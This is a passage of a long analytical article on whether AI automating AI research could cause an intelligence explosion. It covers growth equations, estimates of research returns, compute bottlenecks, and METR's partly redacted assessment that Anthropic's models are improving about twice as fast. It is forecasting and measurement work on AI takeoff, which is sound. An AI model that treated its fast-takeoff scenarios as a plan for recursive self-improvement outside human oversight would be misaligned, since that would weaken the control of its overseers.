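If r stays above 1, Jones's equation with AI labour reaches infinity at a definite date. With r = 3, the first ten doublings take about 15 months, the next ten take a month, and the ten after that take less than two days. All later doublings also finish within 17 months of the start. With r = 1.2, the equation reaches infinity just under five years after the start.

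Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable, and takes the asymptote as a sign that some factor outside the equation must take effect first. But the term "intelligence explosion" still causes misunderstandings. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less.

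Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose efficiency takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. Growth is faster than exponential because each doubling is shorter than the last. But infinitely many of these doublings would take infinitely long, so efficiency always remains finite. Ord shows that growth of roughly this kind follows from the equation dA/dt = A log A, which could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the whole workforce grew.

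On its own, this would be an unlikely special case. It becomes much more important once the model includes the time each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In Jones's equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next one. In reality, a company has to train or update a model before a discovery about training improves its AI workforce. Ord compares this to the howl of microphone feedback. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to make each trip, so the volume rises in steps.

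If the time between AI generations can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains are. For capability to reach an asymptote, growing without limit as a finite date approaches, generations must get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Generation times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to four years, but times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, continuing as 12/n, have no finite total. The size of each gain matters much less, since even a fixed gain per generation would produce an asymptote if the generations got shorter quickly enough.

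A fast takeoff doesn't require an asymptote, though. If each generation took three months, and successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256, efficiency would rise more than 32,000-fold in a year. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord thinks that growth in a plausible explosion would first speed up as AI replaced slow human steps and the generation time fell. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would continue at a steady but much higher exponential rate, and eventually level off as AI approached some limit. A few months of accelerating growth therefore wouldn't show whether a vertical asymptote was coming. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent is faster than exponential, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, the curve never becomes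 vertical.

### How retraining slows the loop

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. But in the r = 3 case, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes ten days. A company that had to train every new model from scratch could keep up that pace only if training also became much faster.

Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests how an explosion could happen even if each new model has to be trained from scratch. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. It can therefore use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training as research speeds up. Suppose that, without retraining, efficiency would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining,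 it would have to double six times, because one doubling is used to halve the training time, so acceleration would take about 20 per cent longer.

Retraining has a larger effect on the most extreme forecasts. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining makes it double only with every two. Under the same rule, ten doublings take 31 months instead of 30 in the worked case with r = 1.2. With r = 3, they take 19 months instead of 15, and some of the efficiency gained goes into faster training instead of better models.

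This calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs before AI takes over all of the research. If full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days, the delay is much longer. In one of Forethought's simulations, AI reached the asymptote after about 16 months with retraining, roughly three times the 5 months it took without. When training runs started at 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time. Forethought concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or AI finds large improvements that don't need retraining.

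Some improvements take effect at once, such as giving a model better instructions and tools, or running it with less precise numbers to save computation. But Ord doubts they could sustain an explosion by themselves. An agent that kept redesigning the software around its model, while the model stayed the same, would probably soon run out of useful changes.

Training can also be shortened only so far. It may become impossible to spread the work over more chips, and companies still have to test each new model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a larger gain in one generation needn't shorten the next generation, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore measures the delay separately from the strength of the feedback, and allows for some of the potential gain being lost during development.

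Growth can be extremely fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. If that minimum were a week and each generation doubled efficiency, efficiency could rise about a thousandfold every ten weeks. The need to retrain makes an explosion lasting only a few weeks much less plausible, but there is only weak evidence that it would prevent a one-year takeoff, because nobody has measured how short a generation could become.

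### More researchers or better ones?

Most of these models describe an increase in the amount of AI labour. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, but the AIs doing it needn't be any cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and considers it a lower limit on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that counting only the amount of labour leads to the strange conclusion that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Numbers can sometimes make up for skill. If a top researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding an idea and a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance, about 1,050 students working independently are as likely to find it. But if the idea is beyond every student,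 adding more of them won't help. Somebody also has to recognise the good idea among all the bad ones.

Identical AI researchers also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's AI teams are much less varied.

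Forethought tries to include ability by converting it into extra copies. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, that counts as one doubling of software. This is reasonable for estimating the speed of research, but it doesn't show what the smarter model can do that the old one couldn't. For that, Forethought uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Forethought suggests that these copies' lead over the best human experts could be about three times as large as the best experts' lead over typical ones. Forethought can't get that figure from the growth equation, so it relies on a guess about how much ability extra effective compute will add, in a range where no one has tested it.

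AI could also become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at most other work. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues separate from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Those broader abilities might depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. Ord adds that even with unlimited effective compute, today's systems might remain weak at work that can't be graded automatically. METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability, could hide these gaps, because it could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, even if the model still learned slowly or lacked originality.

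A model of the loop would have to include how efficiency gains lead to better ideas, and how far skill at AI research carries over to subjects where feedback is slow or unclear, in order to predict superhuman thinking. The extra AI labour might overcome these limits by discovering a better way for machines to learn, as Patel expects. How long that would take depends on how hard the discovery is, which is hard to judge from past efficiency growth.

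## Do the measured returns suffice for an explosion?

If AI did all AI research on a fixed number of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, stayed above 1. No company has handed all its research to AI, so economists estimate r from years when people did the work. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, and accounting for the chips that experiments need can change the conclusion about whether progress would keep accelerating.

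### From growth rates to r

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort is growing just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In Jones's equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple. If AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient in a year, the growth rate of its efficiency is 0.92. If the research staff becomes 2.36 times as large, its growth rate is 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

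Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI lists the main published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Two come from Forethought reports, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and a later one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

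| Estimate of r | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 | Several fields of AI |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mostly language models |

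Davidson and Houlden adjusted their figure for limited computing power and for AI getting smarter over time, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Four of the six ranges run from below 1 to above 1.

The result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have more than doubled every year since late 2022. But these laboratories also use ideas from universities and other companies. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate instead would raise his estimate from 1.07 to about 4.4.

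Efficiency is hard to measure too, because some new methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented figures, it makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the method and then buys many more chips, part of the efficiency gain comes from the extra chips. In a software explosion the number of chips stays roughly constant, so that part would be missing.

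Another of Davidson's invented examples shows how this could inflate r. A company trains a model in 2025 and uses three times as much computing power for its 2026 model. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken ten times the original computing power, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the old algorithms need only 2.5 times as much computing power to match the new ones. With the laboratories' staff growth of 0.86, r is 1.40 by the first measurement and 1.07 by the second. Davidson expects the real error to be small because he guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, when their computing power has grown only a little.

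### Capability and efficiency

A single r doesn't distinguish better AI from more AI. Tadepalli separates them by modelling research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. He proves that if chips and human staff are fixed, a software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the pace in the long run.

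Suppose only efficiency improves. AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest. In the model, the most research a company can produce, compared with its human staff working alone, is:

ceiling = (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. With his baseline value of 0.61, even unlimited AI labour allows at most about 6 times as much research if half the tasks are automated, and about 370 times as much if 90 per cent are.

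If capability alone improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips over all of them. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, so they can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

Each condition becomes a ratio that must be above 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / growth of research labour

capability returns = (k × s × time-horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

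| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth on tasks AI can already do | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, how well tasks substitute for one another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

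Tadepalli uses the time horizon because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. If k is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He then counts only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that comes from better software, because a software explosion adds no chips.

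The capability returns are 3.45 and the efficiency returns are 1.07. This means that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies the capability ceiling by about 11 but AI's efficiency by only about 2.1. The loop can keep accelerating only if each doubling of effort at least doubles both.

The capability figure is based on little data. Tadepalli estimated k from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. If every task over one hour is counted, k falls to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ directly for AI research, and setting it to zero, so that tasks can't substitute for one another at all, has nearly the same effect on the returns. With both changes, the returns are only about 0.5.

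The time horizon is a smaller concern. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmarks had suggested. But if the other inputs are right, the capability condition fails only if the horizon takes more than about 15 months to double. On METR's tasks, it doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and faster after the early years of that period.

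### Why half the simulations explode

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from these ranges. The capability condition held in 85 per cent of them and the efficiency condition in 56 per cent. Both held in 49 per cent, and these runs count as simulated explosions. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, while the reverse happened in 7 per cent.

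Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent "is not the probability" of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. He chose them to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development.

Even if the baseline is exactly right, acceleration would be slow in the long run. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. With returns of 0.99, the median of the lower ratio in his simulations, the growth rate falls by less than 1 per cent per doubling. Someone watching a company's progress would find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

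Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is more likely to limit the loop. Researchers also disagree more about efficiency than about any other input. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column below shows what the efficiency returns would be under each estimate alone.

| Evidence on efficiency | Yearly gain | Growth rate | Efficiency returns |
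|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, excluding hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first estimate is the closest to the quantity used in the model, since the compute needed to run an AI determines how many automated researchers a set of chips can run. But it is based on a small group of open models from between April 2024 and November 2025.

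The last estimate is so low because most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that work best at large scale. Efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Excluding all the rest probably goes too far. Leading companies already train at very large scale, so they could benefit from a new method of this kind without buying more chips. They would miss only the extra gain from scaling up afterwards, which is the part Davidson wants to exclude.

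The model leaves out important factors that could make an explosion more or less likely. It assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI became better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task. It also omits the need for chips to run experiments, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold.

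### Experiments need chips

An AI researcher can propose a new training method in minutes, but testing it may take thousands of chips running for weeks. If a company's chips are already busy, a million more AI researchers might only lengthen the queue of experiments. Better researchers, though, might design smaller experiments and avoid wasting time on bad ideas.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which is separate from the σ for tasks in Tadepalli's model. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits the pace of research however much labour there is, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. But then human researchers alone could cause an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence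 Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that possibility fairly implausible.

One study estimated the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of the same calculation gave opposite answers.

In the first version, research uses labour and raw computing power. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, far above 1, so a limited supply of chips would be unlikely to stop an explosion.

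In the second version, research uses labour and near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs close in size to the company's best model. The best models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests they had no good substitute for them. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, not statistically different from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

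The data are too limited to tell which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has varied a lot.

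The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of computing power. Because that is below 1, chips would be a bottleneck in both versions.

The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If training runs with one-thousandth of the computing power used for a leading model give reliable results, a company can do a thousand of them for each full-sized run it gives up. But small runs poorly predict the benefits of methods that only work well at scale, and those methods have produced most of the measured gains in language models.

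Many forecasts use an elasticity of exactly 1, which means extra labour always helps but computing power keeps a fixed weight. Ho and Whitfill set that weight at about two-thirds, roughly computing power's share of research spending. With chips fixed, only the third that is labour can grow, so r falls to a third of its value, and their language-model estimate would drop from 1.89 to 0.63.

Researchers' guesses imply a smaller weight for computing power. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion, thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 per cent. In the same kind of formula, that means a weight of about 0.22, or 0.37 if λ is 0.6. The estimate of 1.89 would then fall only to between about 1.2 and 1.5, which is still enough for an explosion. These guesses were not tested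 by experiment, but spending shares are also only indirect evidence of how much computing power matters.

An elasticity below 1 would not necessarily prevent a fast takeoff either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by only about 30 times. That limit would rule out growth to infinity, but progress could still be fast enough to take AI from human-level to superhuman within a year.

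The limit of 30 also depends on the starting point. A company with today's chips but only one slow researcher would get the same limit if the formula were calibrated to it in the same way, although hiring a normal staff would surely speed up its research by far more than 30 times.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that these debates start from an overestimate of how much AI helps research today. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies the strengths of the links in the self-improvement loop, and calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

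In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) cites OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process. According to Smith, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the previous one, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

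Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside companies supports the first point. He found that *AI 2027* expected AI to handle tasks more than 100 times as long as those it could complete reliably at OpenAI and Google in 2026. An AI that can do only short tasks still needs people to plan the research and combine the pieces, so making it faster may not speed up the whole project much.

Rising costs are weaker evidence. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more research spending than before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But most models of an intelligence explosion already include this effect, and the disagreement is over whether AI labour grows fast enough to make up for it. Past spending doesn't settle this, because it mostly paid for human researchers, whom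 a company can't copy.

A more basic objection is that Naam may be using the wrong axes. Capability has no natural unit, so a 10 per cent rise on one scale may be a 20 per cent rise on another. Switching to the second scale would double the measured effect of algorithms on capability and halve the measured effect of capability on research speed, so their product would stay the same. These changes cancel only if both effects use the same capability scale. If capability is measured by benchmark scores for the first effect and by the length of tasks in real research for the second, the product could be far too high or too low.

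A capability score can also miss improvements that matter to the loop, such as a new model that does the same work with half the computing power. The strength of the loop may change as AI takes over more of the work. In Tadepalli's model, raising the share of tasks AI does from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the ceiling on research by another 370, so a measurement taken while people still do many tasks could badly understate what happens later.

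Naam says he could be wrong, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped develop the model he uses, are also less confident than he is. In a July 2026 note for METR, they call their suggested values for the model "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how much AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms as it becomes more capable. They say shortages of data, chips or experiments might end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

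Naam's figure is therefore better evidence about the loop in 2026 than about a loop in which AI does nearly all the research. But it counts against forecasts in which an explosion is already under way.

### How big an explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden's study for Forethought starts later, once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They ask how many years of progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year.

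They assume that better software has produced about half of recent progress and more computing power the other half. If computing power stays fixed, all progress must come from software, so to fit three years of progress into one, software must improve at six times its recent pace. At their median initial speed-up of eight times, a year would bring four years of ordinary progress even without further acceleration.

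What happens next depends on r and on how much software can still improve. They put the remaining improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about a tenfold gain in effective compute each year. After many simulations, they reached these estimates:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
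|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in about three years, and then to OpenAI's o3 reasoning model in another three. A similar jump within a year, starting from AI that already matched top AI researchers, would probably produce systems far better than people in many fields, though they might still fall short of superhuman AI.

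Fitting ten years of AI progress into one would require software to have more than 10 factors of ten left to gain and r to stay high until most of those gains had been made. Davidson and Houlden think this is possible but unlikely. Fitting thirty years into one would require about 30 factors of ten, or an entirely new approach to AI.

These chances apply only if AI has fully automated the research and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The study also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and its estimate of how far software can improve is partly guesswork. More chips would speed up progress further. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

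### What companies could measure

Better data on efficiency would improve these estimates most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

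AI companies could measure much of this now. Davidson suggests that they train their newest algorithms with the same amount of computing power as last year's model, then work out how much last year's algorithms would need to match the result. This would give the gain from software alone. They would also need to publish how much their research effort grew over the same period, and to measure the cost of running models as well as training them, since the running cost determines how many AI researchers they can run.

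Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so whether they are a bottleneck needs a separate test. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If teams with a tenth of the usual budget made nearly as much progress, extra AI researchers could be very useful even without new chips. If those teams made almost no progress, an r well above 1 estimated from past growth would be a poor guide to what AI labour could do alone.

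## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The published estimates of r rely mainly on data from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI was doing much of the daily work at leading companies, so outsiders could check more directly whether AI was improving faster as a result. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

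A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free during the work.

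The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

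Anthropic's models used to gain 15 to 16 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, they would gain about 30. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprising if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was already improving, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The best public models on Epoch AI's index gained about 17 points a year in the fourteen months before GPT-5 and about 15 a year in the thirteen months after it, so their rate of progress did not double. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore come from catching up with its rivals. But public scores leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz points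 out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress, but its unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research, as reasoning models did in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

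People still run the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in this area.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

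According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the company's research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they cannot examine the main reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI or reproduce the 80 per cent figure, which is an informed judgement by people who saw the data.

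There is some reason to trust that judgement, because METR could say when Anthropic had removed something important, and it criticised the company openly. But METR depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce that access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

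METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one set of numbers in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

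A British parliamentary committee later asked for the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the full text. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Doubling progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to arrive at a speed-up of about ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

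The first step is to separate the two factors in effective compute, algorithms and chips. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from better algorithms. Suppose each factor used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. To reach two units a year with chips still contributing half a unit, algorithms must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

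Next, she separates researchers from their experiments. In her simple model, the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, doubling the speed of AI research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

In the last step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After a year at double speed, a company has made two years' worth of discoveries and faces the harder problems of the third year, with only the people and chips it would normally have had for the second. AI has to help more and more to hold the faster pace, so she raises her estimate to about 10. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

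Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, so a year's worth of work would take them little more than a month. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

The result depends heavily on METR's doubling. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.4 times, the same as the figure for all developers, the first two steps would give a labour speed-up of only about 3 times, with chips and algorithms contributing equally at the start.

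Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models further speeding up the researchers, who then produce the next models sooner. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But a large speed-up today isn't enough for that, because r would also have to stay above 1, and the published estimates don't settle whether it would.

### Eight times as much code

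Anthropic's own records can be used to estimate a lower bound on how much AI speeds up researchers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic itself warns. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) worked out what the eightfold rise might mean for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard formula gives:

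researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's result stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 for a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers move their hours to other tasks, so they could produce eight times the code in less time only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their hours on coding, and a much smaller gain per hour produces the same eightfold rise.

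But a line of code written in 2026 may do less than one written in 2024, because AI often uses more lines for the same job. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which programmers could use AI, and they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on those tasks. Dividing by a figure near the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the researchers' speed-up falls to around twofold.

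People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write, such as a display of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which made those errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But this doesn't show that Claude saved four years of normal research, because without it the company would probably never have made most of the fixes.

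Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, well below Cotra's 10. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Kwa counts only help with coding and uses data from the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models. Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, called a real fourfold speed-up in all of a researcher's activities "very unlikely". Such impressions can be unreliable. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and much weaker models.

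Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the same small training program run as fast as possible without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because the starting program leaves much room for improvement.

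The company has less evidence about how well Claude chooses what to work on. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how things had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model released five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can therefore catch some mistakes, but it isn't yet better at choosing what to do next than the researchers it works with.

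Faster coding also moves the delay to other steps. Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

### The chips behind the experiments

Cotra's second step keeps the computing power for experiments on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied on 28 November that a sensible company would not do that, because extra chips for experiments become more valuable once AI lets researchers test more ideas. The company should therefore buy more chips or move them from other uses.

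Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's that gives labour slightly more weight than computing power:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

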